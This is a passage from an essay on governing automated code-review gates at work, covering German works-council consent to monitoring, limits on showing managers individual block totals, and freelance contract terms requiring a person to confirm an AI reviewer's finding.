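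Managers who are concerned that someone could hide repeated submissions of dangerous code can have another engineer review a sample of that person's work and discuss it with her. In the shop's example, this would have shown that the colleague with fewer blocks had submitted more faulty changes.

In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer and council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A gate that logs the name of each author whose work it blocks very probably counts as such technology, even if the employer only wants to find faults in code. The council could agree to the gate on condition that managers never see individual totals, auditors report how often wrong blocks are left in place, and nobody faces discipline for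 an honest override. The log can still keep the names, because people investigating a faulty change need to know whom to ask.

Elsewhere, employees may have only a right to information and consultation, or no representatives at all. A union agreement or an employment contract can include the same conditions. For a freelancer, the most useful term would make payment due unless a person confirms the AI reviewer's finding within, say, five working days. The client could still refuse to merge the code in the meantime. A single freelancer rarely has the bargaining power to get this term, but a collective agreement could secure it for everyone on the platform.
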